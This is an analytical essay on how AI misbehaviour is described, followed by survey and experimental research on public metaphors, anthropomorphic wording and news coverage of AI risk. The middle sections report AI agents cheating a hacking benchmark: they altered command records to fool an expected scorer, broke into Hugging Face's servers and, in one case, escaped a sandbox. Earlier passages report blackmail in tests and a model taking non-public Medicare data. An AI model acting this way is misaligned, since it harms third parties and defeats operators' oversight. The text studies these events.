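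In the study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the view that the models misbehaved because they recognized the scenario as fictional. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and the arithmetic example is a reason not to take a model's written beliefs at face value.

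In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticized research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then relied on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and were quick to see human traits in their subjects. The blackmail study is stronger evidence than an anecdote because it reports rates over many runs and varies the conditions. But the 96% rate comes from one carefully built scenario and is almost no guide to how often an office agent will blackmail someone. The researchers who ran the study said they knew of no such case in real use.

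Newer models do much better on these tests, but the improvement is hard to interpret. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in these scenarios but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with noticing a test, misbehaviour rose somewhat.

Researchers have also looked for the cause in training. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model was trained on tasks with known loopholes. After repeated rewards for exploiting them, the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations, even without a threat of replacement or a compromising email. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

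Lynch himself allowed, in an online comment, that models might eagerly take unethical actions "in scenarios we haven't elicited yet".

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and tells it to use that weakness, and no other, to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some tasks were impossible because the program could not be broken in the required way.

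Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a storage area that other agents could see. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the area as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, says they took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat by working out the flag for any task.

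The agents could have submitted the flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how flags were obtained. But some agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would inspect their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. The agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and some learned to make the record of a command differ from what had really happened. METR found such alterations in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the alterations it saw were small trials.

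The agents looked for clues about the scorer on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, among other places. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day, hundreds of agents joined an intrusion into the company's servers, and about 700 took part in all. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own models until 20 July.

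The first public accounts described the agents' motives differently. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test, were "not explicitly hacking" and may not have regarded what they did as cheating. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In a handful of transcripts, an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

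METR also concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. In its August account, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, so the two organizations differ in emphasis, though most agents gave both reasons.

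These numbers are less reliable than they look, because METR had AI agents do the classifying and did not have time to check the results closely. These classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR warns that its classifying agents tended to adopt the point of view of whatever transcript they were reading. However, the message board also supports the finding about the scorer, since much of its traffic was about ways to fool the scorer.

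Later disclosures have mostly added incidents rather than changed this account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records some smaller corrections from before METR's report, including OpenAI's statement that its next flagship model, Astra, was not involved. The larger revision is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later came to see it as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

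### One break-in, described three ways

In terms of prediction, the models in the break-in received a hard task and a growing number of messages, and they output commands that were probable given both.

This accounts for some of the strangest details. Agents understood one another's cryptic messages at once, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and this small addition to the first agent's input was enough to change its output, so that it carried on as though someone in charge had given permission.

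The predictor description also directs attention to training. OpenAI found that agents probed off-limits systems and communicated without permission increasingly often over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. The scoring may also have encouraged cheating, because a stuck agent lost nothing by trying it. Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the test and found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating.

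Someone who knew only that the agents were outputting probable tokens could not have guessed on 9 July what they would be doing on 11 July. Describing them as agents trying to pass a test would have made a correct guess more likely. For example, being stuck on a task strongly affected whether agents discussed it. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

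The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is the best evidence for the agent description. They had the right answers and kept working for days. A habit of grabbing answers does little to explain this, but we would expect it from a system trying to pass a test that it represents as having a second condition. Saying that the agents "believed" there was a second condition is the intentional stance again, and it is useful here for explaining their behavior, whatever was going on inside the models.

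The agent description explains the agents' generosity less well. If each agent was trying to pass its own test, it is odd that some risked failing it to gather information for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run for the group after writing that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Others joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. That explanation relies on the predictor's training history and could not be inferred from the assigned goal.

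A person who feared takeover might say that a swarm of AI systems escaped, seized other people's computers and tried to cover its tracks, and each part of that description has some basis. Of the 100 agents METR examined, 66 mentioned an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, as one would expect from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible.

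"Covering its tracks" is misleading, though, if it suggests hiding from people. The agents directed nearly all their efforts at concealment towards an automatic scorer or automatic security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive humans, such as a harmless-sounding label on a malicious change to some code. The takeover description also predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, which fits poorly with agents that agreed to end their own runs. (An agent whose aim was to help the group might sensibly do that, so this counts only against the idea that each one was protecting itself.)

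All three descriptions are about machines, so they leave out what people did. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. It had systems for monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not run them on this evaluation. In late May, one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the first security alert in July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Bender and Hanna's complaint that talk of autonomous machines displaces accountability applies well here and is compatible with everything METR found about the agents.

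### What happens when a route closes

A system repeating a habit should stall when the habit stops working, whereas a goal-directed one should try something else. The July records include several natural experiments that test this. OpenAI rebuilt the shared storage service after an outage, which erased an earlier message board, and agents had created a new one by 8 July. When Hugging Face rejected their connections as coming from bots, agents looked for other ways in. But after the company revoked their access, some agents decided to wait, and one told the others that the route was dead.

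An OpenAI model did something similar on a task that had nothing to do with hacking. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, an experimental model in training in June had to find how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin complaints. It could not find the figures, so it gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI said the model did not reach patient records. This case weakens the suggestion that the July agents attacked real systems only because their test was about attacking systems.

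This kind of persistence rules out the deflationary description, but the models could still be predictors, as the booking clerk example showed.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Behavior that depends this much on context looks more like a way of handling certain tasks than a fixed aim. The result also means that a low rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

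To tell whether the agents wanted to pass a test or wanted power, an experimenter would have to remove their reason for the break-in, for instance by letting them learn that the scorer accepts any correct flag. If they then submitted their answers and stopped, access would have been only a means to passing. If they kept collecting credentials, the takeover description would be much better supported. METR could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the records provide only weak evidence. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell when they found little there about the scorer, but many agents had stopped running by then, which would have produced the same decline.

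### Lasting aims

The previous section gave four conditions for a takeover: goals that outlast a task, a conflict between those goals and what people want, enough capability to succeed, and a failure of oversight. The evidence from 2026 is much more relevant to some of these conditions than to others.

It is weakest on lasting goals. The project of fooling the scorer did outlive individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger budget, and the successor assigned work to others. An aim could survive this way in a system whose individual agents keep ending. But the project lasted only days and served the test that OpenAI had set. Agents from 13 to 19 July also broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, but METR did not examine their reasoning because OpenAI had set the investigation period to end on the 13th. METR's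 agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which METR thinks such investigations should answer, according to The Decoder.

More incidents would not by themselves show that AI agents have a lasting aim. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public, that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the claims. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have found their own systems hacking into places they should not have. If those figures are right, agents leave their assigned limits fairly often. To show a lasting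 aim, researchers would have to find the same goal repeatedly in agents with unrelated tasks, and find those agents pursuing it even when it did nothing for their scores.

On conflict, the agents clearly did things their operators did not want, for the sake of a score. On capability, they broke into two companies' systems, but they spent days trying to find a general way to fool the scorer and never did, and they got in one another's way. METR doubts that some of their coordination helped.

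The evidence on oversight is much stronger. OpenAI took about a week and a half to notice what the agents on the message board were doing, although they made little effort to hide from people. California's complaint also says that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, an agent got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in.

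## How the press and the public describe AI

Most people know AI from using chatbots, from the news and from films. Few will ever read the transcripts of AI agents breaking into a company. Researchers can get some idea of how people picture AI by asking them what it is like.

### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The researchers recruited about a thousand people a month through the survey platform Prolific, in twelve of the sixteen months from May 2023 to August 2024. The sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. To limit answers written by ChatGPT, the researchers disabled pasting and discarded 276 answers that resembled ChatGPT's own. After this and other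 filtering, they had 11,790 metaphors.

To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A clustering program then put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups, and the researchers merged groups that seemed to express the same idea. For example, they put answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients, under the label "synthesizer". This left 20 "dominant metaphors". They then added leftover answers that were close enough in meaning to one of the 20, but about one answer in ten still didn't fit any of them. Another team might have drawn the boundaries differently, so the exact percentages matter less than the rough order.

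People most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, or to a brain (about 10% each). Search engines followed at 9%, assistants and robots at 8% each, and computers at 7%. Rarer answers included a genie (4%), a child (4%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%, or 57 people).

One person wrote that AI is a computer predicting the next word with no understanding, and some of those who chose a robot had the Terminator in mind. But neither prediction nor takeover was common enough to become one of the 20 groups. This may be partly because the question asked how AI works, not what it might do one day.

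Over the period, comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines less common. The researchers also scored how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, but competence fell by 8%. They surveyed different people each month, so the results show how the mix of answers changed but not whether any individual's view did.

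The warmth and competence scores depend on how close a metaphor's meaning is to long lists of words that people associate with those qualities. The scores can be badly wrong for single answers, such as "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears", which were both scored as warm. These errors may average out over thousands of answers, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on small differences.

People who describe AI as human-like differ in their attitudes towards it. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did, but their metaphors were less warm and they trusted AI less. Non-white participants also gave more human-like metaphors than white participants, but theirs were warmer and they trusted AI more. Older participants trusted AI more than younger ones and were more likely to call it a friend.

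The researchers then tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. The date of the survey, demographic details and frequency of AI use together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Adding the 20 metaphors and the three scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Trust is also a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, since someone can distrust what a chatbot writes without expecting AI to kill anyone.

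### Scoring a sentence for human-like language

The human-likeness scores come from *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), a method for measuring anthropomorphic language in any English text. It relies on English speakers' use of "he" or "she" for people and "it" for things.

A writer whose translation program does badly on long sentences could write that "the model struggles with long sentences" or that "the performance of the model is poor on long sentences". To score the two wordings, a researcher replaces "the model" with a blank in each. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks, then gives a probability for every word that could go there. The score, A, compares the total probability of human pronouns with that of non-human ones:

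A = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

The probabilities in this table are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Wording | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "___ struggles with long sentences" | 0.06 | 0.03 | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 |
| "The performance of ___ is poor on long sentences" | 0.01 | 0.20 | ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0 |

A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun fit equally well. At 0.7, a human pronoun is twice as likely as a non-human one, and at −3.0, a non-human one is 20 times as likely. The average was −3.28 in a random sample of sentences from the researchers' data, so ordinary sentences about a model describe it very much as a thing. Cheng and colleagues recommend that authors reword phrases that use "struggles", because the word suggests that the model has feelings.

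To check the method, two researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to have high scores. But on the larger, random part of the sample, the two agreed only moderately until they had discussed their differences, which suggests that anthropomorphism is hard to define.

The method also has a weakness for comparing descriptions of AI, which is that its score measures how human-like the wording is, not how alarming the content is. One of the paper's examples of a high-scoring sentence begins, "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". This plays down AI's abilities, but the wording is human-like, since "he doesn't actually think" sounds more natural than "it doesn't actually think". Conversely, a sentence about AI wiping out humanity might score low, since an asteroid or a virus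 could do the same.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics. Scores rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers on language models scored higher than other papers. Headlines of news articles that cited the papers scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, later measured the share of computer science abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. That share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models.

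*AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how people describe language models in news, research press, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Most descriptions on every channel scored below zero, meaning they treated a language model as an object. TikTok and Reddit had the widest range, including some very human-like portrayals, and research press had the lowest scores. So the press may well use more human-like language than scientists do, but not in most of its descriptions.

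### How often the news mentions extinction

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, along with interviews with AI professionals. It found people arguing over how developers create AI's abilities, whether an AI system is a passive tool or a "digital mind", and whether to slow development down. The study aimed to map these arguments. Measuring how often the news mentions extinction or takeover would require sorting articles by the harms they report.

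Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, catalogued the negative effects of AI described in English-language news published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched a news database for 41 AI-related terms and kept national outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated. This gave them 163,314 articles, but because of paywalls and missing pages they could retrieve the text of only 42,853. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI and listed the negative effects, finding 47,731 in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these effects into categories by hand, and GPT-4o used those categories to label the rest.

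| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Non-consensual sexual images |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

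The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. The existential category includes AI acting against human interests, so it should contain most stories about "rogue" AI, even those that don't use the word. About 1,180 articles fall into this category, which is 7.2% of the articles that reported harm but less than 3% of all the articles the team could read.

GPT-4o made many mistakes. The researchers kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had identified by hand. In some of these categories, they judged that more than a third of the cases GPT-4o flagged did not belong. Missed cases lower a category's measured share and false alarms raise it, so the real figure for existential risk could be somewhat above or below 7.2%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the figure for societal risks. The effect of the missing articles is harder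 to estimate, because newspapers with paywalls may cover AI differently.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of these articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also reports differences between countries for every type of AI risk except privacy and security.

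These figures conflict with the impression that stories of doom dominate. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020, who described the dominant stories about AI as either threats, including a superintelligence taking over, or miracle solutions. Chubb and colleagues note that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories, not the stories themselves. The scholars had films and novels in mind as well as news. They could also be right about what people notice even if the newspaper counts are accurate, because one article about extinction may reach more readers than twenty about copyright.

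All of this coverage predates the incidents of 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a study of 6,006 articles from 500 outlets by the media-monitoring company CARMA, covers January to June 2026 and so stops just before the Hugging Face break-in. There seems to be no comparable count of later coverage yet, so the evidence on it consists of examples.

In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic set off by a resignation post from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Millions of people had discovered that AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) uses more dramatic wording than the evidence supports. It describes AI agents acting "autonomously and maliciously, beyond human understanding", but METR found that the agents in the July break-in were mostly trying to find out how a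 test was scored and had written down their reasons at length. The article also reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, the blogger Karl Bode complains that many stories about an OpenAI incident described the AI as going "rogue", although the company itself had switched off guardrails. He gives no count. Even if "rogue" did appear far more often after July, this would not prove that the press had started to exaggerate, because there was also more to report.

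### Do ambiguous words serve companies?

When a newspaper calls an AI system "rogue", readers may blame the system before the company that ran it. LaCroix and colleagues argue that much of AI's technical vocabulary helps companies in a similar way. They call this "strategic polysemy" (a polysemous word has several related meanings).

Besides "agent", their examples include "reasoning". In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", the paper that made the method popular, leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, despite its title. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, but in practice it often means that a model does well on some narrow proxy for human preferences. Both words are suited to glosslighting because people who know only the everyday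 meaning will think the product is smarter or safer than it is.

LaCroix and colleagues call a usage strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whatever the speaker intends. This definition is fairer to individual researchers, but whether a usage is strategic then depends on effects that LaCroix and colleagues didn't measure.

Company language may reach the public through news coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of UK media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This gives companies many chances to spread their vocabulary, though journalists don't have to accept it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study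 of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found more critical reporting than earlier work had suggested.

Comparing what a company writes for different readers would give better evidence. If the argument is right, the same company should use "agent" or "reasoning" in the everyday sense in its advertisements but in the narrow sense in court filings or letters to regulators. To show that companies profit, a researcher could check whether investors pay more for a firm after it relabels an unchanged product as an "agent".

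Commercial interest is unlikely to be the only reason people describe AI in human-like language. Ibrahim and Cheng regard such language as an automatic response that even experts have, and they credit it with inspiring useful research. They found that in computational linguistics, papers on ethics were among those that used it most, and many of the researchers who wrote them presumably had nothing to sell. Companies can still profit from the habit, although they didn't create it.

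Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) extend the argument to fear in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They argue that people who protest against "AI" as if it were a single autonomous being support the companies' story about how powerful their products are, and draw attention away from actual harms. A warning can also serve as an advertisement, but if praise and panic both help the companies, it is hard to see what public reaction would count against the theory. Testing it would mean comparing what companies gain from alarm with what they lose, for example through stricter laws or fewer customers.

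### Why counts cannot show that descriptions cause fear

An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators might call AI a thief and say that she doesn't trust it. The lost work explains both the description and the distrust. Persuading her to call AI a tool probably wouldn't make her trust it, because she would still have lost the work.

Fearful people may also be more likely to choose fearful metaphors. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are already afraid of AI, and that 60 of them compare it to a monster, as do 45 of the other 900. Then 57% of the people who use the metaphor are afraid, compared with about 4% of those who don't. The metaphor strongly predicts fear in this example, even though it had no effect on anyone.

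Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues accept that their survey cannot establish whether metaphors change behaviour. The order of the questions is a further complication, because participants gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust. Having just written "thief" could have led some people to report less trust. That would be a real effect of a description, but researchers cannot separate it from existing distrust using these data.

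It is also hard to tell whether news coverage makes people worry about AI. If worry rises after a run of stories about extinction, the stories may have caused it. But editors may also have run them because worried readers click on such stories, or an incident may have caused both the coverage and the worry. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues write that metaphors likening AI to humans strengthen concern about its hypothetical abilities and distract from real harms, which is a version of the distraction hypothesis. Their scores measure how common such language is, so they can't show whether it has either effect.

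Following the same people for several months would help show whether the metaphor or the distrust came first, but something else, such as losing a job, could still cause both. Researchers can remove that problem by randomly assigning the wording each person reads, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), because people's fears and circumstances then don't affect which wording they get.

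## Experiments that change only the wording

In the experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and three colleagues, most of them at New York University, randomly assigned people to read texts that gave nearly the same information in different words. The experiment took place between January and May 2026.

The researchers used Prolific to recruit Americans with no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages, and then answered more questions. They also asked nine comprehension questions and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven right. After exclusions, 815 of the 900 responses remained. The task took 38 minutes on average.

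Two packets were about language models and two were about recommendation systems such as Netflix's and Amazon's. In each pair, one packet used anthropomorphic language and the other avoided it. A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI.

The researchers built the language model packets from a Cloudflare explainer, a feature in MIT Technology Review and OpenAI's announcement of a model called o1-preview. Editing by hand, they replaced verbs that suggest a human mind with plainer ones, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also changed sentences in which the AI acts into sentences in which people use it as a tool. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other read "the mechanisms behind them".

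Both versions therefore present language models as mysterious. Even in the plain packet, a computer scientist describes one ability of these models as "beyond what we can explain with statistics", which is close to the opposite of calling AI "just statistics". The experiment compares human-like wording with plain wording. No participant read a deflationary description, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one reassures people.

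The two versions also differ slightly in content. In the human-like packet, a team at OpenAI is working out how to stop a hypothetical superintelligence "from going rogue", while in the plain packet the same team is looking for ways to get predictable and reliable results from very advanced models. This gave readers of the human-like packet a little more reason for alarm, so finding no difference in their answers would be slightly stronger evidence that wording doesn't matter.

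### What a Bayes factor measures

Many psychologists report p-values, which can count against the idea that a treatment does nothing but never in its favour. Hou and colleagues wanted to be able to conclude that wording makes no difference, so they used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if a rival hypothesis is true:

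BF = P(data | no difference) / P(data | some difference)

The odds you should now give a hypothesis are the odds you gave it before, multiplied by the Bayes factor. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have an allergy or a cold, and itchy eyes are three times as common with an allergy as with a cold. Itchy eyes have a Bayes factor of 3, which turns even odds into three to one, or a 75% chance of an allergy. If the doctor had started at 20%, the same symptom would have raised the chance to only about 43%.

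By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and a factor above 10 is strong evidence. Anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

### Results by outcome

The surveys covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers took the average change in answers among readers of the human-like packet and subtracted the average change among readers of the plain one. For the Doomsday packet, they only compared answers before and after reading.

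All the factors in this table are in favour of no effect, so a number below 1/3 is evidence that there was one.

| Outcome | Wording, both technologies | Wording, language models only | Doomsday packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
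| AI will match doctors | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.2 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| AI will match teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | 5.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| AI will replace experts | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| AI can replace human contact | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| The six items above, combined | 9.2 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Safety testing works | 8.0 | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| AI is good for society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 0.000007 |

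With both technologies pooled, the evidence favours no difference between the wordings on every outcome except whether AI will match human teachers, where it is inconclusive. For language models alone, it favours no difference on seven outcomes and is inconclusive on the other six.

The loss-of-control questions come closest to measuring fear of takeover. One was whether humans may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. Someone who started at even odds would be 88% confident that wording makes no difference after applying the pooled factor of 7.1, but only 66% confident after applying the factor of 1.9 for language models alone.

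The two figures differ partly because pooling averages two small differences in opposite directions. Compared with plain wording, human-like wording raised agreement by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale when the packet was about language models, and lowered it by about 0.06 when the packet was about recommendation systems. Both differences could easily be noise. The figure for language models is more relevant, because people who fear a takeover are picturing something more like ChatGPT than Netflix's suggestions. A rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that the true effect for language models could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3 points.

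The results also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. Their Bayes factors compared no difference with the hypothesis that wording typically shifts answers by around an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved the expected shift, only two of the language model outcomes still favoured no difference, down from seven, and only three of the recommendation outcomes, down from ten. None switched to favouring an effect. So the experiment is decent evidence against wording effects of half a point, but much weaker evidence against effects of a tenth of a point.

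The comprehension test also removed more people from one group than the other. Of the 200 people assigned to each language model packet, 38 who read the plain version and 25 who read the human-like one are missing from the final sample, perhaps because the plain text was harder to follow. The remaining readers may therefore differ in more than the wording they saw. Even before reading, the human-like group rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points more favorably. Measuring changes instead of final answers corrects for much of this, and on that question both groups moved by 0.13 points.

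### Did the Doomsday packet raise fear of losing control?

The Doomsday packet contained unedited excerpts from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

After people read one of the five packets, their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Readers of the other four packets became slightly more positive on both questions, so answering twice doesn't by itself make people more negative. Some of the drop might still come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

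The result for loss of control is odd. After several pages about AI systems that seek power and resort to blackmail, agreement that humans might lose control went down slightly, and the Bayes factor is inconclusive. The explanation is probably in the questions, which were different in the two surveys. The first survey included mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The second had more extreme ones, such as the one about being unable to turn AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group:

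| Packet | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

The groups started with almost the same level of agreement, and the Doomsday readers ended with the highest. Their agreement fell by about 0.4 points less than the average for the other four groups, which suggests that the packet made them more worried about losing control. The researchers didn't test this comparison, and the gap between the Doomsday readers and people who read about language models is only about 0.2 points. But I wouldn't take the inconclusive factor as a sign that warnings have no effect on this fear.

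The subject of the packet also mattered more than its wording. Agreement fell by 0.35 points on average among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. People given either language model packet had just read that nobody fully understands these models, and one of the later statements was that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. Some of them may have been agreeing with what they had read.

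### The writing task

The researchers also tested whether people pick up anthropomorphic language from what they read and use it themselves. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a person chatting with an AI system. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, counted the anthropomorphic phrases in their descriptions, and the researchers checked a sample of its counts by hand.

The packets about language models provide strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that the two wordings do not differ in their effect, at least within the hour. The result for recommendation systems is inconclusive.

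Hou and colleagues also report "strong evidence" that people used more human-like language after reading the Doomsday packet. But the factor they report is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the thresholds in their own appendix. It would raise a 50% probability to 73%. The number might be a misprint, but the appendix tables can't be used to check it because they list factors only for the survey questions. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the claim that frightening texts make people talk about AI in more human terms has little support.

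### Trust in invented products

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked whether describing a product in human-like terms makes people trust it more. Emily Bender, one of the researchers, has long criticised such wording.

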